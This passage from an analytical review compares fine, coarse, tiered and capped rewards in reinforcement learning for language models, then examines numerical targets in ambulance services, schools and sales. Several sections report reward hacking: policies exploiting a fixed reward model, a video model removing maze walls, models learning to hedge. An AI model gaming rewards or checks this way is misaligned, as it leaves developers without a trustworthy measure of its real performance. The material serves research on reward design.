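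3. The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε². It is highest at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9 and the average is 5/6.

No tolerance can do better than 5/6 with the continuous score. If there are only two levels, a pass mark halfway between them makes both measures equal 1, because every good response passes and every bad one fails.

A badly placed pass mark loses much of this benefit. Suppose it is a distance δ from the centre of a level, with δ no more than ½. Two equally good responses from that level end up on opposite sides with probability

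2 × (½ − δ) × (½ + δ) = ½ − 2δ².

If the pass mark is in the middle of the level, δ is zero and two equally good responses fall on opposite sides of the mark half the time. The one above the mark then gets a full point more than the other, however close their original scores were.

With normally distributed errors, the levels overlap, so no pass mark separates them perfectly. The table applies their formulas to two levels two standard deviations apart, with no tolerance.

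| Outcome | Continuous score | Pass mark at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Better response scores higher | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Better and worse response tie | 0% | 26.7% |
| Worse response scores higher | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Equally good responses tie | 0% | 73.3% |

The pass mark removes about two-thirds of the reversals, but it also turns many correctly ranked pairs into ties. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of discriminative ability and specificity still improves at every tolerance below one level. But at the best tolerance for the continuous score, the improvement approaches zero when the errors are very small compared with the gap between levels, because the continuous score is then already almost perfect. The average also gives both measures equal weight, which may not suit a developer whose model still has a lot to learn.

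### Reward clustering

In practice, nobody knows where the levels are. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them afresh for each batch of responses, using a method they call reward clustering:

1. Score each response four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the units in the reward model's network. The spread of these scores is a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.
2. For each pair of responses, treat the scores as independent normal variables and calculate the probability that they are within Δ of each other.
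3. Merge similar responses into clusters, provided that this probability is above a limit p* for every pair in a cluster.
4. Rank the clusters by average score, and use each cluster's rank as the reward for the responses in it.

The method works with existing reward models and makes training about 15% slower. The designer has to choose Δ and p*. Viswanathan and colleagues chose them using only 13 handwritten prompts, setting Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8 for Skywork V1.

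If switching off units barely changes the Wimbledon scores, the seven names in the table form two clusters. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh get the higher reward, so the spurious gaps between them disappear. But Cabal and Farah get the lower reward along with Sock and Hingis, so training treats the men's doubles champions as wrong answers. For ArmoRM, Δ is 0.08 and all the scores lie within 0.053 of each other, so every name ties and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

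Rounding the true goal loses only a limited amount of value, by the earlier argument about bounded errors, but a developer can only round the reward model's scores. Clustering removes both real and spurious differences smaller than Δ, and it leaves larger errors in place.

### The Ties test

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts that test how reward models handle questions with several correct answers. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. The standard score combines two checks. The accuracy check requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one. The margin check requires the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one to exceed the spread of scores among the correct answers. A reward model can pass both checks even if it always scores red above green.

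Viswanathan and colleagues applied their own measures to these prompts, counting any gap below 10% of the spread of scores as a tie.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
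| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

All four raw reward models separated correct answers from wrong ones well, but they treated equally good answers as tied less than half the time. Clustering raised the average of these two measures for every model, by between 1.5 and 11.4 points.

Clustered scores did much worse than raw scores on the standard accuracy check. Skywork V1 passed on 99.0% of prompts with raw scores and 74.5% with clustered ones, and GRM fell from 83.3% to 35.3%. The check is strict, because a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer fails the whole prompt, but these are large losses. The gain in specificity may also be less reliable than it looks, since an appendix to the paper reports a specificity of only 43.6% for clustered Skywork V1 with the same number of dropout runs, hardly more than for the raw scores.

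Viswanathan and colleagues also tried giving the top half of the responses a 1 and the rest a 0. This raised specificity to about 60% but reduced discriminative ability to about 67%. If seven answers are correct and three are wrong, some correct answers get a 1 and others get a 0.

### Training on clustered rewards

To test whether clustering leads to better policies, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. In most of the training pairs, the preferred response was the one that followed the instructions correctly. In the other 10% or 20%, the two responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the preferred one contained hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against these reward models.

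With 20% spurious preferences, training on the raw scores improved correctness at first and then reduced it as the model hedged more and more. In response to a riddle, the model suggested "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" at step 32. By step 112 it was adding "possibly" to most of its sentences. With clustered scores, the model hedged less and remained about as good at following instructions. With 10% spurious preferences, training on the raw scores still reduced correctness, but by less.

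Clipping the most extreme scores worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the flaw carries more weight, clipping may reduce the reward for correctness instead of that for hedging.

This is direct evidence that coarser scores can reduce the damage from a faulty proxy, because only the treatment of the reward model's scores differed. But the experiment favoured the method, since preferences for correctness far outnumbered those for hedging. If a reward model scored hedging higher than correctness, the gap in scores could exceed Δ, and clustering would preserve it.

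Next, Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same Llama model with the four existing reward models from the Ties test, without adding a flaw. They used 60,000 prompts, half from mathematics and instruction-following datasets and half from real conversations. They tried two strengths of KL penalty, with three runs for each setting, and tested the trained models on instruction following, school mathematics and harder competition problems. Clustered rewards did significantly better than raw ones in 10 of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

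"Significantly" here means by more than one standard deviation over three runs. That is a low bar for claiming an improvement, although chance alone is unlikely to produce ten results in one direction and none in the other. This criterion can also miss failures. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average score on the competition problems was 51.6 with raw rewards but 33.4 with clustered ones. The drop did not count as significant because one of the three clustered runs had collapsed, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3 points.

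Clustered training also failed on the competition problems with ArmoRM and the weaker penalty. In both cases, the model answered the example questions in its prompt instead of the one it was supposed to answer. Viswanathan and colleagues note that training on raw rewards sometimes led to the same failure.

Where training was stable, the benefit of clustering could be small. With the stronger penalty, clustering raised the score on the competition problems from 51.9 to 52.6 with Skywork V1 and from 48.5 to 49.0 with GRM. The untrained model scored 47.2.

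All the training runs used the same base model and algorithm, GRPO. None left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so we cannot tell how much clustering helped by making the scores coarser and how much by preventing GRPO from magnifying small gaps.

### Whether quality comes in a few levels

The argument for discretisation assumes that people can distinguish only a limited number of quality levels. In support, Viswanathan and colleagues cite *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), which points out that a rater may find several ratings of the same response reasonable, so requiring a single choice loses information. Two equally good responses can therefore get different ratings, but this does not establish that quality itself has levels.

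Comparisons between chatbots provide more direct evidence. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question and choose the better of two anonymous answers, or declare a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that draws made up about 30–40% of the results in three datasets from the site. Draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions, 35% more likely on highly objective ones, and less likely on the most subjective ones.

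Tang and colleagues also found that draws were hardly more common between chatbots with similar overall ratings. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that draws do become more common the more evenly matched the chatbots are, with a median rate of 21.1% among the closest pairs. The findings may differ because the second study measures closeness by head-to-head results instead of overall ratings.

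Draws fit the assumption well for questions like the Wimbledon one, and less well for stories or advice. A draw may mean only that the difference was too small to notice. As with the cups in Luce's coffee example, a reader might see no difference between consecutive drafts of a story, yet clearly prefer the last to the first. Any boundary between levels would then separate two drafts that the reader finds equally good. The training runs tested mathematics and instruction following, where it is usually clear whether an answer is correct, so the results may not carry over to creative writing.

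AI judges, language models that compare or rate responses, do not reliably identify these ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of comparisons on single questions and had difficulty recognising the ties that people reported. AI judges that rate one response at a time can instead produce too many ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that such ratings were very often tied and distinguished poorly between better and worse responses.

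### Grading scales for AI judges

A developer who asks an AI judge for a rating also has to choose a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured the agreement between the average human rating and the average model rating with a statistic that equals 1 when the two are identical for every item.

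| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but this is not evidence that fewer levels are better, because raters could use fractions on every scale. They could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100, so the study tested the range of the numbers and not their granularity. Agreement also did not rise steadily as the range shrank, since it was higher on the 0–100 scale than on the 0–10 scale.

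The low result for 0–10 may partly reflect who the raters were. The six men agreed with each other less on that scale than on 0–5 (0.836 against 0.904), while agreement among the six women barely changed. The best scale also depended on the task, and was 0–10 for open-ended questions from the MT-Bench benchmark and 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences were.

### Learning from graded preferences

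Annotators can often say how much better one response is than another, and ordinal reward models learn from these graded labels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extended the usual two-way choice to any number of levels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used human labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with a middle level for responses that are about equal.

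Their reward model gives each response a continuous score. Let s be the difference between two scores. Six thresholds, ζ₁ to ζ₆, divide the possible differences into seven bands, one for each label. The probability that an annotator chooses label k is

P(k) = σ(ζₖ − s) − σ(ζₖ₋₁ − s), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

with ζ₀ at minus infinity and ζ₇ at plus infinity. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together, so the designer does not have to decide in advance how large a gap "slightly better" should mean.

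On the original RewardBench test, the ordinal model made 282 ranking errors, compared with 433 for a standard Bradley–Terry model trained on the same dataset. The average gap between the two scores in those errors was 0.50 points for the ordinal model and 3.83 for the Bradley–Terry model. Part of that difference may come from the ordinal model's smaller overall scale, because its training method penalises large thresholds, and standardising the scores would remove this part. The best version of the ordinal model had the highest average score in seven of 12 comparisons with three other ways of using graded labels.

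Adding thresholds to a finished reward model worked less well than training with them from the start. The best model with added thresholds predicted the exact label for 16.1% of test pairs and came within one level of it for 48.7%, compared with 29.7% and 72.5% for the model trained with thresholds. This suggests that training has to supply some of the information needed to recognise near-ties.

The thresholds in an ordinal reward model sort differences between scores into bands but leave the scores themselves continuous. Ordinal models therefore differ from discretised ones, although Viswanathan and colleagues describe the two as structurally identical. Two responses whose score difference falls in the "about equal" band can still score 0.80 and 0.81, and GRPO would then give them advantages of −1 and +1.

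## Training with fine, coarse and capped rewards

Reward clustering rounds an existing score and changes nothing else about the training. Most other studies that compare fine and coarse rewards also change what the reward measures, so the number of levels may not explain the difference in results. Many of them compare pass/fail rewards with partial credit, which scores an unsuccessful attempt by how far it got. Partial credit gives a system more to learn from, but it can reward behaviour that does not lead to success.

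### Groups with nothing to learn from

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of attempts at the same problem. Under a pass/fail reward, a group has no differences if every attempt fails or every attempt passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts teaches the model nothing is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of ten with no signal |
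|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 59.9% |
| 1% | 90.4% |

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs. With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, 60–70% of groups typically gave no signal. With their version of partial credit, the figure stayed below 25% for most of training.

A pass/fail reward gives a strong signal when success is rare but not absent. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) shows that if a share p of a group's attempts is correct, each correct attempt has a standardised advantage of √((1 − p)/p). If only one of 16 attempts is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong attempt gets −0.26.

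A pass/fail reward can also be too easy to earn. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, trained a model to solve mazes by generating a video of an object moving from start to goal. They tried one reward for reaching the goal and another for following the best path exactly. Neither improved the model much. Few attempts matched the whole path, so most scored zero under the exact-match reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model already reached the goal in every 3D maze in the test but followed the best path in only 65.3% of them, so a reward for reaching the goal could not teach it to avoid detours.

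Partial credit worked better. It gave the model credit for the share of the best path it completed before its first mistake, so a model that first went wrong at step 7 of 10 scored 0.6, whatever it did afterwards. The final reward combined this share with a bonus for an exact match and a check that the maze stayed the same throughout the video. Training with this reward raised the rate of exact matches to 94.4% in 3D mazes but lowered it from 56.9% to 47.9% in irregular mazes. Liu and colleagues first had to train the model on demonstrations, because an untrained model almost never got far enough to earn useful partial credit.

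They added the check on the maze because the model could otherwise score well by altering it, such as by removing walls in later frames. This loophole would exist even without partial credit, since an object can also reach the goal through a missing wall.

### Credit for the wrong things

Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with two different rewards. One was pass/fail, giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The other had five parts: 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for putting an answer in the required format, 0.15 for recognisable units, 0.2 for a well-formed fraction in the working, and a penalty of 0.25 for breaking a conservation law. Yang capped the total at 1.

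In Yang's worked example, the correct answer is 19.6 newtons, and four of eight attempts reach it. The advantages below follow from the rewards in that example.

| Attempt | Five-part reward | Advantage, five-part | Advantage, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four attempts) | 1.00 | +0.96 | +1 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 42.0, with a fraction only | 0.30 | −0.83 | −1 |
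| 19.8, with units only | 0.25 | −0.96 | −1 |
| No answer | 0.00 | −1.59 | −1 |

The well-presented answer of 42.0 gets less than half the penalty given to the near miss of 19.8. If the group had contained only the four failed attempts, the pass/fail reward would have given no signal, but the five-part reward would have given 42.0 an advantage of +1.23. Training would then have made that wrong answer more likely because it was well presented.

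In Yang's data, the five-part reward changed the order of 14.3% of pairs within groups, and 87% of those changes were among wrong answers. After the same number of training steps, the model trained on the pass/fail reward led by 4.9 to 8.9 percentage points on three of four open-ended benchmarks and trailed by 0.7 points on the fourth.

Yang ran the five-part version only once. Across three pass/fail runs, the standard deviation was 6.4 points on the benchmark where pass/fail had its largest lead, but under 2 points on the other two where it led, so the two smaller leads are more convincing. The experiment shows that credit for units and presentation was a poor guide to physics. It does not isolate the effect of granularity, because the extra reward levels came from measuring different things.

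In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some failed attempts had positive advantages. They trained models to judge which of two answers was correct, with rewards of 1, 0.5, −1 or −2. In one example, a wrong verdict had a reward of −1, but its group averaged −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. In a batch from early in training, 18% of attempts were failures with a positive advantage. This cannot happen with rewards of 0 or 1, because a failure never scores above the group average.

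The proposed remedy is to subtract from each reward either the group average or a minimum standard for a correct verdict, whichever is higher. With a standard of 0, the wrong verdict's advantage becomes −1. The change lowered average accuracy by about 1.5 points on the kind of problem used in training. It raised accuracy on mathematics by 1.5 points for the model trained on coding, and accuracy on coding by 0.2 points for the model trained on mathematics.

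This remedy stops training from encouraging failures but does not correct their ranking. With a standard of 1, all four failed physics attempts would have negative advantages, but the well-presented 42.0 would still get the smallest penalty.

### When passing more tests is not progress

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding programs by the share of tests passed, the simplest form of partial credit. Pass/fail is a coarser version of this score that separates only 100% from everything below it, so the two rewards differ in little besides granularity. The finer reward did worse than pass/fail on three of five benchmarks.

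They attribute this to the large number of easy tests. In 53% of the training problems, the untrained model already passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times out of five. Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones. A program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.9. A program that passes both hard tests but fails four easy ones because of a small bug scores 0.8, so training favours the first program.

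Their recalibrated reward gives each test the weight

exp(−αρ) / N(ρ),

where ρ is the share of the model's programs that pass the test, N(ρ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, and α sets how much extra weight hard tests get. Even with α at zero, the 18 easy tests now share a total weight of about 1, as do the 2 hard ones. The program that passes only the easy tests scores 1, and the other scores 14/18 + 1, or about 1.78.

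The harm comes from easy tests that some programs still fail. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to each score and to the group average, so it cancels out. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that easy tests dominate the average, is therefore not quite right.

The table shows the share of competition problems from the website Codeforces that the trained models solved.

| Reward | Problems solved |
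|---|---|
| Pass/fail, standard GRPO | 31.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% |
| Recalibrated partial credit | 37.6% |
| Pass/fail in the new method | 34.7% |
| Same, plus share of tests passed | 35.8% |
| Same, plus recalibrated partial credit | 40.4% |

About 3 of the 8.8 points that the new method gained over standard GRPO come from other changes, such as favouring solutions that take fewer attempts. On top of these changes, adding the plain share of tests passed gained only about 1 point, while adding the recalibrated share gained almost 6. Both add levels to the score, so the difference comes from how well those levels track progress.

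The model could revise each program up to three times. Partial credit scored every version separately, whereas the pass/fail reward scored the whole series, so the timing of the rewards may explain some of the gap.

### How many tiers

A reward can also have a few tiers, making it finer than pass/fail but coarser than a continuous score. *SSL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tiers to train models that operate computer and phone screens. A click outside the target earns nothing. A click inside earns 1 plus a bonus of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20, which increases towards the centre. Any correct click therefore earns more than a wrong one, and the bonus affects only how correct clicks rank against each other.

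| Average score on short tasks | Pass/fail | Continuous | Tiered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | 75.6 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 82.0 | 83.7 | 85.3 |

With only 40% of the training data, the smaller model with tiered rewards matched or exceeded the pass/fail model trained on all of it. The tiered reward also outperformed a continuous one, but Wu and colleagues took the continuous reward from an earlier method instead of using their own score unrounded, so we cannot attribute the difference to rounding.

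They did vary the number of tiers within their own method. The overall average was 66.9 with two tiers, 70.5 with four and 69.6 with eight. The drop from four to eight is smaller than the reported variation between repeated runs, which was 1.2 to 1.8 points for averages of this kind. Two tiers seem too few, but the results do not show that eight are too many.

Wu and colleagues argue that tiers reduce noise. Clicks that miss the centre by 45 and 50 pixels get different continuous scores but may fall in the same tier. The variance of the training updates was 2.1 to 3.5 times as high with continuous rewards as with tiers. However, variance also depends on the size of the rewards. Unless the algorithm standardises the rewards, halving them all would cut the variance to a quarter without making the updates more informative. A fair comparison would divide the average update by the standard deviation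 of the updates, but Wu and colleagues report only the variance. Their theorem about this ratio compares tiered rewards with pass/fail ones, and its proof replaces the tiers with the continuous score, so it gives no reason to prefer tiers to a continuous score.

Tiered rewards also keep the faults of the measure they are based on. For Sudoku, Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for each 3×3 block that resembled the solution. In about 8% of attempts during training, the model scored above 0.7 out of 1 on the blocks but failed the full check, typically by repeating digits in a row or column.

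Garg and colleagues trained judges with two rating scales, one with four levels (−2, −1, 1 and 2) and one that ran from 0 to 10, which they call a 10-point scale. On the kind of problem used in training, average accuracy over 16 attempts was 37% with the finer scale and 56% with the coarser one. The share of questions that the judge got right at least once in 16 attempts was slightly lower with the coarser scale, at 83% compared with 85%. The coarser scale therefore made the judge more consistent without extending the range of questions it could get right.

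The scales differ in more than their number of levels, so that number may not explain the result. On the four-level scale, a negative rating means that an answer is probably wrong, and there is no neutral rating. The 0–10 scale has a midpoint and no negative numbers. Testing a scale with ten levels, half of them negative, would help to separate the effect of the number of levels from the effect of having negative ratings and no midpoint.

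### Rounding a reward model and updating it

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) changed only the granularity of a reward model's score. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The reward model compared each response with a reference answer and scored it between 0 and 1.

| Reward | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% |
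| Rule-based check, pass/fail | 57.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% |
| Updated reward model, rounded to 0 or 1 | 57.9% |

Rounding the scores of the reward model that was updated at each training step lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points, whereas keeping the reward model fixed lowered it by 19. For each update, a rule-based checker identified a correct response, a language model rewrote it to end in a wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score the original higher. The checker suited this role because 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, although it missed more than a third of the correct ones.

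Hong and colleagues did not test a fixed reward model with rounded scores. Rounding would probably not have helped, because the average score rose to almost 1 as the policy learned to exploit the model, and any response that scored above 0.5 would have counted as correct.

### A ceiling on the reward

The fixed reward model failed even though its scores could not exceed 1. A ceiling limits a reward's range but does not reduce the number of levels within that range.

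Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward with a ceiling that rises quickly at first and then flattens gradually. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their method compares the reward model's score for a response, r, with its score for a reference response to the same prompt, r_ref:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))).

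This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, so the reward is the estimated probability that an annotator would prefer the response to the reference.

| Lead over the reference | Reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 |

A policy that starts out about as good as the reference is on the steepest part of the curve, so its early improvements raise the reward the most. Extreme scores earn little more reward than good ones. When a response ties with the reference, an error in its score can raise its reward by at most 0.5, however large the error is. The curve therefore protects against heavy-tailed errors, as any cap on the reward for each response does.

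The curve also favours consistency. A policy that always leads the reference by 1 point has a shaped reward of 0.73. A policy that leads by 12 points one time in ten and otherwise ties has a higher raw average, 1.2 points, but an average shaped reward of 0.55. This preference for consistency helps if the large leads are errors, but it discourages the better policy if they are real.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with two sets of preference data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses, the model trained with this method had a win rate at least 5 percentage points higher than models trained with other ways of shaping the reward. The method also withstood reward hacking through two full passes over the training data. These results come from one small model, so they do not show how long the protection lasts under much stronger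 optimisation.

The curve always rises, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. If an accurate answer scores 1 point above the reference and a flattering but false one scores 3 points above it, their shaped rewards are 0.73 and 0.95, and training still favours the false one. An algorithm that standardises rewards within each group can also restore small gaps near the ceiling to full size. A ceiling doesn't correct errors well below it either. Yang's cap gave all the correct physics answers a reward of 1 but left the wrong ones ranked by presentation.

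### Learning speed, noise and divergence

When a policy trained on pass/fail rewards outperforms one trained on partial credit, the partial-credit policy may have diverged from the goal, or it may only have improved less. Comparing its scores before and after training helps to distinguish the two.

| Benchmark | Before training | Pass/fail | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysOlym-A (physics) | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
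| PhysReason (physics) | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 22.7% | 31.6% | 29.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.1% | 30.5% | 29.6% |

The partial-credit columns use Yang's five-part reward and Wang and colleagues' plain share of tests passed. Partial credit improved the model in three of the four rows, and the 0.6-point fall on PhysReason is too small to count as a decline. The more likely explanation is that the models spent some of their training on presentation and easy tests, although final scores cannot rule out an earlier peak. A coding comparison from November 2026 likewise found no significant difference in reward hacking between dense and sparse test rewards.

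In the maze and programming experiments, too, finer rewards helped the model learn, because they gave it a signal where pass/fail gave none. The argument for tiers over continuous scores is mainly about noise, and the greater consistency of Garg and colleagues' judges probably also has to do with noise.

With Hong and colleagues' fixed reward model, the score approached the maximum while accuracy fell far below its starting level, which makes this the clear case of divergence. Updating the reward model prevented this drop in accuracy with both continuous and rounded scores.

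## Targets and scores observed in institutions and deployed AI systems

Ambulance crews, teachers and salespeople have worked to numerical targets for decades, with jobs and bonuses at stake and years to learn how to change the numbers. Few laboratory experiments have stakes that high or give people that long to adapt. But researchers who study institutions rarely have a direct measure of the goal and can seldom assign targets at random. Many of the targets use the coarsest possible scale, on which each case either counts or does not, so they are useful evidence on whether a coarse scale keeps a proxy from diverging from the goal.

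### The eight-minute ambulance target

English ambulance services had until March 2001 to start reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies (category A calls) within eight minutes. Only three services managed it that year. From 2002 the government made the target part of a published rating of zero to three stars, and the chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. The results below come from *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) and cover 32 services in the first year and 31 in the last.

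| Standard | Role in the ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Minor target until 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

On the key target, the worst ambulance service improved from 42% to 68%, while the best improved only from 87% to 88%. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that, in a later period, "green" patients, who were not in immediate need, had no target and sometimes waited several hours.

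The eight-minute target gave no credit for arriving in five minutes instead of eight, or in nine instead of twelve, although every minute affects a patient's chance of survival and nothing changes abruptly at eight. In a Scottish study of people whose hearts had stopped, 6% of those reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%. Inspectors found that staff commonly believed arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure.

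The inspectors also plotted the number of responses at each response time. This number should fall gradually as the times get longer. In about a third of services it dropped abruptly just after eight minutes, and in some it spiked at eight, because staff had "corrected" slower times. As a check, the inspectors used the responses between seven and eight minutes to predict the number in the following minute. In most of the suspect services, the actual number was outside the expected range. This method can exaggerate the gap, because the corrected calls also raise the prediction.

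Even so, the inspectors estimated that the largest corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, compared with improvements of up to 20% since 1999. The corrections therefore did not account for most of the reported progress towards the target.

Each service also decided for itself which calls belonged in category A, which was a less visible problem. The share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. Suppose a service reaches 700 of 1,000 category A calls in time, or 70%. If it moves 70 of the late calls to a lower category, it has reached 700 of 930, or 75.3%, and meets the target without any ambulance arriving sooner. Staff at many services alleged that this happened, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. A later audit found inaccurate records of response times at six of the 31 services, and some of those six had changed a call's category after the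 ambulance had arrived.

Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without the published ratings, and all three reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. Wales responded by lowering its target to 65% and then 60%. The countries differed in other ways, and auditors blamed the Welsh results partly on old vehicles and inflexible shifts. Still, the comparison suggests that the same coarse proxy had little effect under weak pressure, and that stronger pressure brought both faster ambulances and false records. Nobody measured how many more patients survived. Bevan and Hamblin recommend recording how often crews restart a patient's heart, partly because faster response times would look suspicious if that figure did not improve.

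### Why effort gathers at a threshold

Suppose a school is judged by how many pupils score at least 60, and each pupil's score varies around an expected value with a standard deviation of 5. A teacher has time to raise one pupil's expected score by one point.

| Pupil's expected score | Increase in the chance of passing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 7.9 |
| 70 | 0.9 |

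The same lesson is worth nearly 2,000 times as much to the school if it goes to the pupil scoring 60 instead of the pupil scoring 40. If the school were judged by its average score, all four pupils would count equally.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found this pattern in Chicago. Two reforms, a local one in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, pressed schools to get pupils over a set standard. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils tested after each reform with earlier pupils who had similar previous results. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach infer that where the standard was set determined which pupils got teachers' time, although they observed test scores and not teaching.

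Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call such distortions threshold effects, and point out that a threshold also gives good performers a reason to slip back towards it. Trying to prevent this by basing next year's target on this year's result creates a ratchet effect, because anyone who does very well now faces a harder target later. Soviet factory managers knew this problem, and a saying from the 1950s was that a wise director fulfilled 105% of the plan but never 125%.

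English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Some of the improvement was real, and patients were more satisfied. But the most common length of stay was close to four hours, and some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of meeting the limit. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly.

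In the most harmful case that Bevan and Hood describe, an eye clinic met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Measuring new patients' waiting times more finely would not have prevented this, because the harm came from leaving follow-up appointments out of the target.

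### Quotas and commissions

Sales quotas tie salespeople's pay to reaching a threshold. Manufacturers sell more at the end of their financial year, and less at the start of the next, than in the middle, beyond the usual seasonal variation. This is what we would expect if salespeople hurry or delay orders to suit their quotas.

A pharmaceutical company in an emerging market paid its salespeople a quarterly bonus of about 2.5% of their territory's quota if sales reached the quota, and no bonus otherwise. In October 2008, at the urging of Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013), the company switched to a commission of 8.33% on all sales above 70% of the old quota. Sales exactly at the old quota paid the same under both plans. Sales at 85% of the old quota paid nothing under the bonus plan but half the bonus under the new one, and sales at 120% paid two-thirds more than before.

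The table converts their estimates into percentage differences from sales in the middle month of a quarter.

| Share of quota reached after two months | Bonus: last month | Bonus: month after | Commission: last month | Commission: month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already met | −34% | +36% | +32% | +5% |
| Two-thirds or more | +16% | +3% | +10% | 0% |
| One-third to two-thirds | +5% | −11% | +5% | 0% |
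| Under one-third | −27% | +18% | −17% | +8% |

Under the bonus plan, sales fell in the last month of the quarter in territories that had already met the quota or had little hope of meeting it, then rebounded the following month, probably because salespeople saved orders for the next quarter. The pattern was reversed in territories between one-third and two-thirds of the way to the quota, where salespeople seem to have moved orders forward from the next quarter. Both patterns almost disappeared under the commission plan.

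Kishore and colleagues estimate that the new plan raised sales per person by about 24%, with the largest improvements in the least productive territories. An increase is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Every territory switched at the same time, so there was no control group. Average quarterly sales per person rose by only 10%, from 26.2 to 28.9 in the paper's disguised units. The 24% estimate depends on adjusting for each territory's quota, which the switch lowered. Without that adjustment, the estimate was 56%.

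The people who set quotas often have quotas too. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) examined pay records from 244 firms. A sales manager close to their own quota has a reason to keep a weak salesperson and lower that person's quota, because a vacant position brings in no sales. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of such decisions about poor performers.

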